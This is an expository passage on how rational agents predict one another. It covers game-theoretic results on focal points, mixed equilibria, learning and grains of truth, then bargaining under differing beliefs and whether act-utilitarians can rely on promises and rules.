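People who could pick any number most often chose 7, but those trying to pick the same number as a partner most often chose 1, probably because it comes first and they expected their partner to notice that too. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, other researchers have widely replicated these results. If 40% of people choose 1, two strangers will both choose it 16% of the time, even though they could have picked any number.

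There are at least two explanations of how people do this. In cognitive hierarchy theory, Ann guesses Ben's first inclination, or what he would guess about her, and responds to that. In team reasoning, she asks which rule would work best if they both followed it. Suppose they can meet at either of two pleasant cafés that are hard to tell apart, or at a dull one. If Ann expects Ben to follow his first inclination, she picks one of the pleasant cafés and may well miss him. If they both reason as a team, they meet at the dull one because it is the only one that stands out. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments comparing the theories. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so a forecaster can't assume that people always use the same method.

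Focal points also become less reliable when the players disagree even slightly about where to meet. In experiments that Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich published in 2008, a difference of about 2% between the players' payoffs made them match less often, in some games, than if they had chosen at random.

### Two people who want to outguess each other

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Ben each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins if the pennies match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Ann expects Ben to play heads, she plays heads. If Ben foresees that, he plays tails, and then she should have played tails, and so on. Whichever sides they choose, the loser would have won by switching.

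The only equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to use a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Here each player chooses heads or tails with a probability of 50% each. If one player leans slightly towards heads, the other can exploit it, so a player who notices the lean in her own play has a reason to get rid of it. When Ann and Ben want to meet, however, a slight lean towards the station grows because it gives both of them a reason to go there.

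A forecaster who knows that both players want to win and that both play the equilibrium can do no better than give heads a 50% chance. Learning more about the players' values won't improve the forecast.

The probabilities needn't be equal. Penalty kicks in football are a good test because the ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta analysed 1,417 penalties from professional matches. Kickers were more likely to shoot to one side than the other, and the table shows how often they scored.

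| | Keeper dives to the less popular side | Keeper dives to the more popular side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to the less popular side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kicker shoots to the more popular side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

Let g be the chance that the keeper dives to the less popular side. In equilibrium, the kicker must do equally well on both sides, because otherwise he would always shoot to the better one:

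$$58.3g + 95.0(1-g) = 92.9g + 69.9(1-g)$$

This gives a g of about 42%. The same calculation for the keeper puts the kicker's chance of shooting to the less popular side at about 39%.

| | Equilibrium | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper dives to the less popular side | 42.0% | 42.3% |
| Kicker shoots to the less popular side | 38.5% | 40.0% |

Palacios-Huerta also looked at 42 players individually. With few exceptions, their success rates on the two sides were statistically indistinguishable, and their earlier choices didn't help predict their later ones. A forecaster who knew only the scoring rates could therefore have predicted the kickers' overall choices to within two percentage points. For the next kick, she could only have said that the shot had about a 60% chance of going to the more popular side.

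Professional footballers have a lot of practice at being unpredictable and good reasons to be. Laboratory volunteers often depart from the equilibrium, as in the repeated matching pennies games that Kfir Eliaz and Ariel Rubinstein reported in 2011. A forecaster may be able to predict the choices of players like these correctly more than half the time.

### What players must know for their forecasts to fit

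Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) that two players' forecasts of each other form an equilibrium if each knows the other's values, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's forecast. The players don't need a common prior.

Suppose Ben thinks that Ann might play heads. He knows her values, her forecast of his play and that she is rational, so he must believe that heads is a best reply to her forecast. Every move Ben thinks Ann might make is therefore a best reply to her forecast, and the same reasoning applies to the moves Ann thinks Ben might make. This is the condition for an equilibrium, with the players' forecasts in place of their strategies.

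The randomness in a mixed strategy can consist entirely of the other player's uncertainty. Ann may have firmly decided on heads and Ben on tails, as long as each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either.

When there are three players, two of them can disagree about what the third will do. Ann might think there is an 80% chance that Carol will go to the station, while Ben thinks it is 30%. No single strategy for Carol fits both forecasts. For games with more than two players, Aumann and Brandenburger therefore also required that the players have a common prior and that their forecasts be common knowledge. By Aumann's earlier theorem on agreement, Ann and Ben must then have the same forecast of Carol. The conditions also prevent Ann from treating Ben's and Carol's choices as linked.

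These results show when forecasts are consistent with each other, but not how players could come to have such forecasts. When Ann and Ben are trying to meet, neither knows the other's forecast. Players can also make correct forecasts for the wrong reasons. *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology* (Zambrano, 2004) shows this with two competing firms that each choose how much to produce.

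Suppose each of two firms maximizes its profit by producing (12 − x)/2, where x is the output it expects from the other. If both expect 4, both produce 4, and both forecasts are right. But each firm may wrongly believe that the other would produce 4 whatever the other expected. If a false rumour then led the second firm to expect 6, it would produce 3, and the first firm would still predict 4. Zambrano says that in such cases the players reach equilibrium "by accident", because each is wrong about how the other chose.

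### A game in which learning fails

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that in some simple games, perfectly rational players who don't know each other's values can't improve bad forecasts of each other's actions by playing the same game many times.

Their example is matching pennies with different prizes. Ann still wins when the pennies match.

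| | Ben plays heads | Ben plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays heads | Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone | Ann buys Ben a coke |
| Ann plays tails | Ann buys Ben a bag of chips | Ben buys Ann a milkshake |

The two players play once a day, and their tastes never change. Each knows how much he or she likes every prize and dislikes paying for it, but doesn't know the other's tastes. Foster and Young first assume that the players care only about the current day's game.

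Ben has alternated between heads and tails for ten days, and he played heads yesterday. Ann predicts tails, so she will certainly play tails to match him. If Ben is good at predicting Ann, he knows this and plays heads to avoid a match. Her forecast is wrong because she acted on it and he predicted that she would. The same thing happens whenever either player's forecast makes one side of the coin strictly better for that player. For both to predict well, at least one of them has to randomise, and the other has to know the probabilities.

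A rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same to him. Suppose the first ten days lead Ben to give Ann a 12.7% chance of playing heads. If u is his utility for each outcome, he is indifferent only if

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

For example, suppose eating the chips is worth 1.3 to him, drinking the coke 1, buying the cone −1 and buying the shake −1.2. If p is his probability that Ann plays heads, heads is better than tails for him by 2.5 − 4.5p. He is indifferent only if p is exactly 5/9. If p is 0.556, tails is better by 0.002, and a perfectly rational player chooses tails every time.

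Ben will not reach exactly 5/9 by luck or by learning. His forecast can depend only on his initial beliefs and the record of play, since he can't learn what Ann will do from his own tastes. After ten days there are 4 to the power of 10, or about a million, possible records, so he can have at most about a million different forecasts. Each one makes him indifferent only if his tastes satisfy one exact equation. Foster and Young assume that his tastes are random draws from a continuous range, so the chance that they satisfy any particular equation is zero. The chance that they satisfy any of a million equations, or any of those that could come up in an endless game, is also zero. So neither player ever randomises, and on every day at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

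Foster and Young credit James Jordan with using this kind of argument in 1993 to show that short-sighted players can't learn a mixed equilibrium. Their own theorem also covers players who care about the future, who might use long and complicated patterns. They say that a player learns to predict if the average squared error of her forecasts goes to zero:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - q_t)^2 = 0$$

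In matching pennies, p_t is the probability of heads that one player forecasts on day t, and q_t is the probability with which the other player plays heads. The forecaster has to predict q_t, not the result of a coin toss, and she can make some bad forecasts as long as they become rare.

The theorem starts from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each action some chance. It then adds small random amounts to the payoffs, and each player knows only the amounts added to their own. For almost all such amounts, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles close to an equilibrium. This is true for any initial beliefs, any way of learning from observed moves, and any degree of patience short of weighting all future rounds equally.

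For patient players, Foster and Young begin by supposing that both eventually predict well. Since the game is nearly zero-sum, and each player can get close to zero on average by tossing a fair coin, neither can expect to do much better than zero. If Ann were nearly certain to play heads, Ben would predict it and easily gain more than this limit allows. So there must be some long stretch in which both randomise every day. A player who randomises every day must be indifferent between playing heads throughout the stretch and playing tails throughout. Foster and Young show that this again requires an exact coincidence in her payoffs, which has probability zero.

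Even if Ann always knew exactly which tastes are consistent with Ben's moves so far and how likely each is, her forecasts would stay wrong for almost every individual Ben she might be facing. They would be right only on average across all the possible Bens.

How much this matters for real people depends on how closely they match the assumption of perfect rationality. Suppose Ben chooses by the rule from inverse planning, in which larger mistakes are rarer, with a β of 10. If tails is better by 0.002, he plays it 50.5% of the time, whereas a perfectly rational player would always play it. Ann could forecast that quite accurately, and the contradiction disappears. The theorem shows that perfect rationality can prevent players from learning to predict each other, but it doesn't show that ordinary players can't learn to do so.

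### Giving the truth some weight

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). In their model, players of a repeated game start with probabilities for the strategies the others might be using, update them by Bayes's rule, and choose the best reply. If the initial probabilities give any positive weight to the strategies the others are really using, which game theorists call a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other. In time, their behaviour comes to look like an approximate equilibrium.

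If Ben's strategy doesn't involve randomising, a simple calculation shows why a grain of truth is enough. Suppose Ann initially gives his true strategy a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each time he makes a move that she gave a probability of at most one half, Bayes's rule at least doubles the probability she gives his true strategy. That probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most nine times, however long they play.

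If Ben does randomise, a standard result limits the total error instead. When Ann's initial weight on the truth is w,

$$\sum_{t} E\big[(p_t - q_t)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

If w is 1 in 1,000, the right-hand side is about 3.5, so Ann should expect fewer than 14 rounds in which her forecast is off by 50 percentage points or more, even if the game never ends.

So for almost all tastes in Foster and Young's game, at least one player's beliefs must lack a grain of truth. The economist John Nachbar argued in a series of papers from 1997 onwards that we should expect this. Suppose Ann and Ben play ordinary matching pennies, and each believes that the other is tossing a biased coin with an unknown bias. Each calculates how often the other has played heads and chooses the best reply for the next round, a method economists call fictitious play.

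Suppose Ann starts as though she had already seen Ben play 1.5 heads and 2 tails, and Ben starts as though he had seen Ann play 2 heads and 1.5 tails. Both play tails once. Ann then plays tails and Ben heads for two rounds, both play heads for three, Ann plays heads and Ben tails for four, both play tails for five, and so on, with each spell one round longer than the last. After about 200 rounds, each player's estimate of the chance that the other will play heads always stays between 45% and 55%, although neither ever chooses at random. Each is wrongly certain that the other's strategy ignores earlier rounds.

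Zambrano explains that if Ann and Ben try to fix this by considering more complicated strategies, their best replies also become more complicated, so each one's beliefs may still leave out what the other is doing.

Nachbar showed that this happens for a systematic reason. Suppose Ann uses a strategy that never randomises. If Ben has to consider that strategy possible, it seems reasonable that Ann should consider that Ben might use a simple variation of it. In this variation, he plays the opposite of whatever her strategy prescribes, so Ann loses every round. But if she could learn to predict him, she would match him and win. So either she can't learn to predict a strategy that she considers possible, or her original strategy wasn't a best reply.

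### Beliefs that include the other player

For more than twenty years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper, researchers had only small examples of beliefs with a grain of truth. One uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, then defect forever. This is one of the strategies each player considers possible, so both players' beliefs contain the truth. Without any binding agreement, they either cooperate forever or defect forever from some round on.

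Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this is fragile. If each player also thinks the other might play tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider. Leike and his coauthors looked for a set of strategies large enough to contain every strategy a computer program can carry out, as well as the best replies of players who think the others might use any strategy in the set.

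Two programs that predict each other by simulation never finish, because Ann's program runs Ben's, which runs Ann's, and so on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out what Westley thinks Vizzini will think, so that he can guess which of two cups Westley has poisoned.

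Leike and colleagues avoid the endless simulation with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can use the oracle to check whether another program's probability of producing a certain output is above some number. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability exactly equals that number, in which case it may answer at random.

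Suppose Ann's program asks an oracle whether Ben is more than 50% likely to play heads, and plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Ben's program asks the same about Ann, but plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If Ben were more than 50% likely to play heads, the oracle would say yes, Ann would certainly play heads, and Ben would certainly play tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming that Ben is less than 50% likely to play heads also leads to a contradiction. The only consistent possibility is that both are exactly 50% likely to play heads, and they get these equilibrium probabilities from the oracle, which answers each question yes or no with equal chance.

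The set of strategies that can use such an oracle has the required properties. Leike and colleagues also proved that a program can approximate some reflective oracles more and more closely, although it can't compute how close its approximation is.

A grain of truth isn't always enough if the players don't know what game they are in. In another of their examples, two players meet in matching pennies without knowing the rules or even that there is another player. The one who wins by matching repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds. The other always plays heads and wins the remaining third. Either could win every round by noticing the other's pattern, but each began with a strong belief that any departure from its own pattern would mean getting nothing forever. Each correctly predicts the results of its own pattern but never tries another, so it never learns that this belief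 is false.

Leike and colleagues address this problem with Thompson sampling. A player picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, weighted by how likely it currently thinks each one is, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. This makes the player try actions it would otherwise avoid. If all the players do this, the chance that each is playing an approximately best reply approaches 100%. They still may not learn how the others would react to moves that nobody makes.

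That left Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and choose the best reply. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper suggested a solution but neither constructed the set of strategies it needs nor proved that it works, and they do both. They show that if players start by giving some probability to every strategy that can use the oracle, they eventually behave as in an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players care almost entirely about the current round, each ends up playing heads about half the time, and neither can predict the other's next move.

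Nachbar's argument doesn't rule this out, because it depends on a strategy that never randomises. For some randomising strategies, Wyeth and colleagues' set contains no such strategy that always picks one of their reasonably likely moves. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because it requires payoffs that could be any real number. Here the payoffs must be computable, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two options exactly equal in value.

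The main weakness is the assumption that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Rather like Grand Central Station, the oracle gives players something outside themselves to agree on when they can't settle the matter by reasoning alone. People who play rock, paper, scissors have nothing like it. Wyeth and colleagues note that someone who has seen an opponent favour rock would naturally play paper instead of choosing at random.

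### Forecasting from outside the game

All these difficulties arise for players who act on their forecasts. Foster and Young stress that someone who only watches may still see regular averages. For example, when players use fictitious play in games like matching pennies, the overall frequencies of their actions approach the equilibrium even though they never learn to predict each other.

After 5,050 rounds of the fictitious play described above, Ann has played heads 51% of the time and Ben 50%. Each player has changed sides only about 50 times, so an observer who always predicts that they will repeat their last move is right 99% of the time. Ann and Ben have seen the same moves, but they predict from the averages, so they still think each round is close to a coin toss.

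The observer's rule works so well because neither player uses it. Suppose she tells Ann the rule, and Ann starts copying Ben's last move while Ben plays as before. Ann wins about a hundred rounds in a row. Her run of tails then changes the frequencies that Ben responds to, and he begins to switch sides every three rounds, so the rule now predicts his next move correctly only two times in three.

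## Rules, promises and bargains that make agents predictable

An agent whose choices depend on beliefs that others can't see becomes easier to predict if it limits its choices by signing an agreement, making a promise or adopting a rule. A forecaster can then work from the terms, without knowing what the agent expects to happen in the distant future. This helps only if the agent keeps to the terms, even when it no longer thinks that doing so is best.

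### A bargain between two donors

Suppose Ann cares about people alive now and Ben cares mostly about the distant future. They can pool their money to make 12 large grants a year, each to either a clinic or a seed vault meant to last for centuries. A clinic grant is worth 10 to Ann and 2 to Ben, and a vault grant is worth 1 to Ann and 8 to Ben. If they can't agree, they give separately, which is worth 48 a year to Ann and 36 to Ben.

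Many agreements would make both of them better off. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), proposed a way to single one out. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement with the highest product of the two sides' gains:

$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$$

Here u is what an agreement is worth to each side, and d is what each would get without one.

| Grants to the clinic | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
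|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 30 | 270 |
| 6 | 18 | 24 | 432 |
| 7 | 27 | 18 | 486 |
| 8 | 36 | 12 | 432 |
| 9 | 45 | 6 | 270 |

The solution is seven grants to the clinic and five to the vault. Changing the units wouldn't affect this, since doubling all of Ben's numbers would double every product and seven would still have the largest. The solution depends on what each side could get alone, so if giving separately were worth 72 to Ann instead of 48, it would be eight grants to the clinic.

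Once they have signed the contract, Ann can predict the year's grants without knowing Ben's view of the far future. If the contract also lists the months, she can predict each grant. The critic in the LessWrong thread himself thought that two equally intelligent people with different values could strike a Nash bargain and then predict each other from the compromise, to the extent that they could enforce it.

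But the contract has to specify acts, not just aims. Suppose Ann and Ben instead promise to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with a weight of 2 on hers and 3 on his. A grant to the clinic then scores 2 × 10 + 3 × 2 = 26, and a grant to the vault scores 2 × 1 + 3 × 8 = 26. Every split of the 12 grants is equally good, so no one can predict the split from the pledge. If Ben reads something that raises the vault's value to him from 8 to 9, all 12 grants should go to the vault. If the value falls to 7 instead, all 12 should go to the clinic. So Ann again needs to know Ben's beliefs to predict where the grants will go, and she needs to know them more precisely than before.

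*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which is about two parties who build a machine to act for both of them, lists the problem of ties among the limits of its method. The critic also refused this kind of pledge, saying he couldn't join a long-term bargain in which he and people like Yudkowsky each maximised a combination of their utilities unsupervised, because neither side could trust the other to do it properly.

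He and Yudkowsky were well placed to bargain in one respect, because they cared about different periods. Suppose two people have 100 to spend now and another 100 to spend in 30 years. One has a discount factor of 0.95 a year, so he values money he controls in 30 years at only about 21% of money he controls now. The other doesn't discount. If they split both sums equally, the first values his share at about 61 and the second values his at 100. If the first instead takes 90 now, and the second takes the other 10 and all of the later sum, those values rise to 90 and 110. The weakness of this deal is that the first person receives his whole share 30 years before the deal ends.

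### When the two sides believe different things

The critic thought that two people with different values and different beliefs could still bargain, but couldn't expect to reach a Pareto optimal agreement, which is one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. The further their beliefs diverged, he said, the worse their bargains would be.

A bet is a simple counterexample, because it looks better to both sides the more they disagree. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that a new vaccine will pass its trial this year, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. They bet 10 at even odds. Ann expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and so does Ben, who wins if the vaccine doesn't pass. If their estimates were 60% and 40%, each would expect to gain only 2, and if they were 95% and 5%, each would expect to gain 9.

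They can't both be right. The bet only moves money from one to the other, and somebody who thought the vaccine had an even chance would expect neither to gain on average. But people decide whether to sign an agreement based on their own beliefs, so a known disagreement gives them one more thing to trade.

Critch showed that the best agreements between people with different beliefs must contain bets. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20, and none 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

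The robot can't achieve this by giving their utilities fixed weights. If the weights are roughly equal, it halves the cake whatever the colour, and if they are very unequal, it always favours the same person. Critch proved that under any Pareto optimal plan, the machine has to judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and change the weights as it makes observations. The weight on each person's utility after the machine observes o is proportional to

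$$w_j \times P_j(o)$$

where w_j is the weight that person started with and P_j(o) is the probability that they gave to the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 9 to 1. With those weights, the robot does best to give Alice the whole cake. The calculation has the same form as Bayes's rule, but it changes whose wishes count as well as whose beliefs do.

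Stronger disagreement makes the bet better here too. If Alice and Bob had each been less than two thirds sure of their colour, they would have preferred to halve the cake.

The effect on forecasting is mixed. Alice and Bob agree on what the robot will do if it sees red and what it will do if it sees green, but each is 90% sure of getting the cake. Someone who knows the agreement but has no idea which colour the robot will see can't say who will get it. The weight the robot gives each owner can also shift a lot over many observations. If the robot makes ten observations, six red and four green, and both owners stick to their original 90%, Alice ends up with 81 times Bob's weight. An outsider who knew only that the owners had started with equal weights would predict the robot's next actions poorly.

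This kind of deal is also less useful to people who disagree mainly about the distant future. Ann and Ben can't collect on a bet about the year 2300 as they can on a bet about this year's vaccine trial, and a machine can adjust their weights only in response to something it has already observed. They would have to find nearer events for which their theories of the future imply different odds.

Critch's result also assumes that the two sides' beliefs are common knowledge and that neither wants to change its mind as a result. He calls this assumption critical. By Aumann's theorem, Alice and Bob must then have different priors. If Alice thinks Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should treat his confidence as evidence. Critch suggests she might then give up some of her weight in exchange for his information.

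### When each side hides what it knows

In the critic's worst case, neither side has any idea what the other is predicting. Such hidden beliefs do prevent some good bargains.

Ann and Ben's bet is equivalent to a sale. Ben sells Ann a ticket for 10, and it pays her 20 if the vaccine passes. She values the ticket at 0.8 × 20 = 16, and he expects it to cost him 4 on average, so each expects to gain 6. Suppose neither knows the other's estimate, and they agree to name their values and trade at the midpoint. If Ann claims the ticket is worth only 8 to her and Ben honestly says 4, she pays 6 and expects to gain 10. Ben has a similar reason to overstate his value. If both misstate their values, they may fail to trade even though both would have gained.

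Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can fully remove this problem. They considered one buyer and one seller of a single object. Each knows their own value for it but not the other's. The two values are independent, and their ranges overlap, with every value in each range having some chance of occurring. Either side can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no form of bargaining leads to a sale in exactly the cases where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

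They worked out how much is lost when both values are equally likely to be anywhere in the same range. The best result comes from a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied, in which both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. With the ticket's range of 0 to 20, a buyer with value v offers two thirds of v plus 1.67 in equilibrium, and a seller with value v asks for two thirds of v plus 5. They therefore trade only if the buyer's value is at least 5 more than the seller's.

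Ann, who values the ticket at 16, would offer about 12.3, and Ben, who values it at 4, would ask for about 7.7, so they would still trade at 10. But if the ticket were worth 11 to her and 8 to him, she would offer 9 and he would ask for 10.3, and they would miss a deal worth 3 in total. On average, traders miss 44% of the sales that would benefit both, but lose only 16% of the total gain because the missed sales are those with the least to gain. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to add 3.33 per pair of traders, which equals the average gain per pair from all those sales.

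So even when both sides hide their values, the deals that fail are the ones where those values differ least. The critic was right that bargaining suffers when neither side knows what the other expects, but wrong to blame divergence. A bet adds a complication, because Ben's willingness to sell might mean that he has heard something about the trial. Myerson and Satterthwaite rule this out by assuming that the two sides' values are independent.

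Their result is less discouraging in some cases. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, each with equal chances, trading at 2 whenever both are willing captures every beneficial trade. In *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, McAfee (2007) found that hidden information eliminates at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2015) dropped the usual assumption that utility is the sum of money and the object's value, and found that fully efficient trade is then generally possible as long as people's utility doesn't respond too strongly to their private information.

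Critch adds that people bargaining over a machine have reasons to misreport other things besides their beliefs. For example, Ann would get eight clinic grants instead of seven if she could convince Ben that giving separately was worth 72 to her. A forecaster should therefore expect the signed contract to be a better guide than what each side claims during the negotiations.

### Promises between people who always do what is best

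If no court will enforce the contract, Ann needs some other reason to expect Ben to keep it. Suppose Ben is an act-utilitarian, someone who thinks an act is right only if no other available act would produce more total welfare. Each month, he will ask whether keeping his word is still best. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that people who knew each other to be perfectly rational act-utilitarians couldn't rely on one another's word at all.

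In the earlier game, Ann and Ben want to meet for lunch at either the station or the café. This time Ann can send a message, and she writes that she is going to the station. Even though they want the same thing, Ben should act on the message only if he expects it to be true, and Ann has a reason to make it true only if she expects him to act on it. As Piper restates the argument in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, Ann's act depends on Ben's expectations, which depend on her act, so neither of them has a starting point for deciding what to do.

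Hodgson applied the same reasoning to promises. A donor tells a clinic's manager that he will fund the clinic next year. As in the earlier example, he rates the clinic 1 unit above the school and will revise this figure before he pays, with a spread of 2. The manager will hire nurses in advance if she is at least 90% sure of the money. If she hires them and the money doesn't come, this does 3 units of harm.

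| What the manager does | Harm if he breaks his promise | Chance that he keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Hires the nurses | 3 | 98% |
| Waits | 0 | 69% |

If she hires the nurses, the donor will switch to the school only if his estimate moves against the clinic by more than 4. If she waits, a move of more than 1 is enough. So she is right to rely on him if she hires and right not to if she waits, and he does what he thinks best in either case. Even if both are rational and benevolent and know this about each other, they could end up in either outcome.

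The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, he thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that these utilitarians know only what the example states, whereas real people know more. If the manager also knows that donors in her town have nearly always paid what they promised, she can hire the nurses, and the donor then has a good utilitarian reason to pay. She can know this and still be an act-utilitarian. *What Would Lewis Do?* reports that Lewis rejected consequentialism in ethics, so he wasn't defending his own morality.

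Lewis's reply answers Hodgson's claim that such people could never have a reason to rely on each other. It doesn't explain how they would first build up the record of kept promises, and Piper still argues that a society in which everyone is openly and perfectly act-utilitarian is incoherent. The reply is probably enough for forecasters, because they rarely meet an agent with no history.

Peter Singer tried to find a reason inside the example itself. One of his replies, described in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, is that a statement can be true in only one way but false in many. If Ann could be at any of five places, and Ben thinks her message is as likely to be false as true, he has a 50% chance of finding her at the place she named and a 12.5% chance at each of the others. He should go where she said, so she should tell the truth. But according to the handout, this advantage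 disappears when there are only two possible places, as with the station and the café.

Singer also argued that an act-utilitarian has a reason to keep his word because doing so supports a useful practice. Hodgson had already considered this argument, and thought that people who formed a habit of keeping promises would be partly giving up act-utilitarianism, since the habit would sometimes lead them to do things they knew weren't for the best. The handout adds that a single broken promise does very little damage to the practice, so this reason to keep a promise is weak.

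Most later discussion has gone against Hodgson. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, says that critics have seriously weakened his argument, and she accepts that a general convention of promise-keeping would let people form expectations and so escape the circle. But she points out that the convention doesn't give an act-utilitarian a reason to keep a particular promise when breaking it would do more good. The philosopher W. D. Ross imagined a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good if kept and 1,001 if broken, after counting the disappointment and the damage to trust. An act-utilitarian should break it, but Ross thought most people would keep it unless the difference were much larger.

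A forecaster should therefore treat an act-utilitarian's promise as a prediction. Singer more or less agreed, since he interpreted "I promise to do it" as a statement that the speaker now thinks it best, expects to do it, and knows that the listener will count on it. According to the handout, this is less useful than an ordinary promise because the speaker may change his mind. The promise still matters when the listener relies on it, as in the example of the manager's nurses. It matters least when nobody else would ever know. If somebody promises a dying man to give his property to one person, and later finds that another would make better use of it, most of the act-utilitarian reasons for keeping the promise no longer apply once the man is dead.

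### What a rule gives the forecaster, and what it costs

An agent can also stop deciding case by case. *Act Utilitarianism and Promise Keeping*, an essay on a personal website, summarises John Rawls's 1955 proposal that a utilitarian can decide the practice of promising is good and join it. By joining, he gives up the right to reconsider each promise, so other people can rely on him. The essay objects that this helps only people willing to judge rules rather than single acts.

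A rule can make an agent predictable even if he hasn't promised to follow it. Suppose the donor from the earlier model announces that he will fund whichever project saved more lives per dollar in the latest published audit. Somebody who wants to predict his grant can read the audit. She doesn't need to know his long-run estimate or how he will revise it, because both of them can see the facts that decide the grant. She does need to interpret the audit as he does, and to be sure that he means to follow the rule.

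The cost depends on how much the donor thinks he knows. Suppose, as before, that the clinic leads by 1 unit in the near term and that his long-run estimate has a spread of s. The rule then always picks the clinic, even when he thinks the school is better overall. By his own reckoning, the average amount he gives up on each choice is

$$\text{cost} = s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{1}{s}\right) - \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)\right]$$

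where φ is the height of the bell curve at a given point and Φ, as before, is the share below it.

| Spread of his long-run estimate, s | Chance of the clinic without the rule | Cost of the rule per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 54% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 50.4% | 39 |

With the rule, the forecaster is certain that the donor will choose the clinic in every row. But the donor gives up the most by adopting the rule when the forecaster most needs it. A donor with an s of 0.5 gives up almost nothing, but he was already easy to predict. A donor with an s of 100 would have to gain 39 units from being reliable before the rule was worth adopting, although the clinic's near-term lead is only 1. Agents who care greatly about the distant future, and think they can foresee it, have the least reason to adopt such a rule.

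This changes if the donor is overconfident, for example if his projections account for only 1 part in 10,000 of the variation in long-run effects but he accepts them at face value. Compared with always funding the school, he then does about 0.9 units better on average if he decides case by case, and 1 unit better if he follows the rule. So the rule makes him completely predictable and slightly improves his choices. Liberman makes a similar point about promises, since people tend to favour their own interests when they work out whether breaking one would do more good.

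Rules can also have exceptions. Suppose s is 10 and the donor funds the clinic unless he thinks the school is better overall by more than some threshold. The table gives the value of his choices relative to always funding the school.

| The school must be ahead by more than | Chance of the clinic | Average value per choice |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 100% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 98% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 86% | 3.0 |
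| 5 | 73% | 4.1 |
| 0 (case by case) | 54% | 4.5 |

With a threshold of 10, he recovers more than half of what he lost under the strict rule, and the forecaster is still right 86% of the time. This is roughly Ross's attitude to promises, that only a large advantage justifies breaking one. Singer's version, that people should have a habit of keeping promises unless doing so has a clear disutility, is similar in practice.

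A rule can still cause trouble in cases that nobody had in mind when writing it. If malaria disappears from the district, the audit may still report last year's figures, and a donor who follows his rule strictly will pay for an empty clinic, though the forecaster will have predicted him correctly. If he makes an exception on the spot, he does more good, but she learns that the rule had limits he hadn't told her about and should trust his next announcement a little less.

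The MIT handout argues that an agent may be right to accept such losses. Parents who love their children will sometimes give them a small benefit rather than give a stranger a much larger one. Parents who could always choose the stranger in those cases wouldn't love their children in the ordinary way, and that would be worse overall. Similarly, a donor may not be able to be both reliable in general and flexible whenever flexibility would help.

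### Whether people trust those who judge each case

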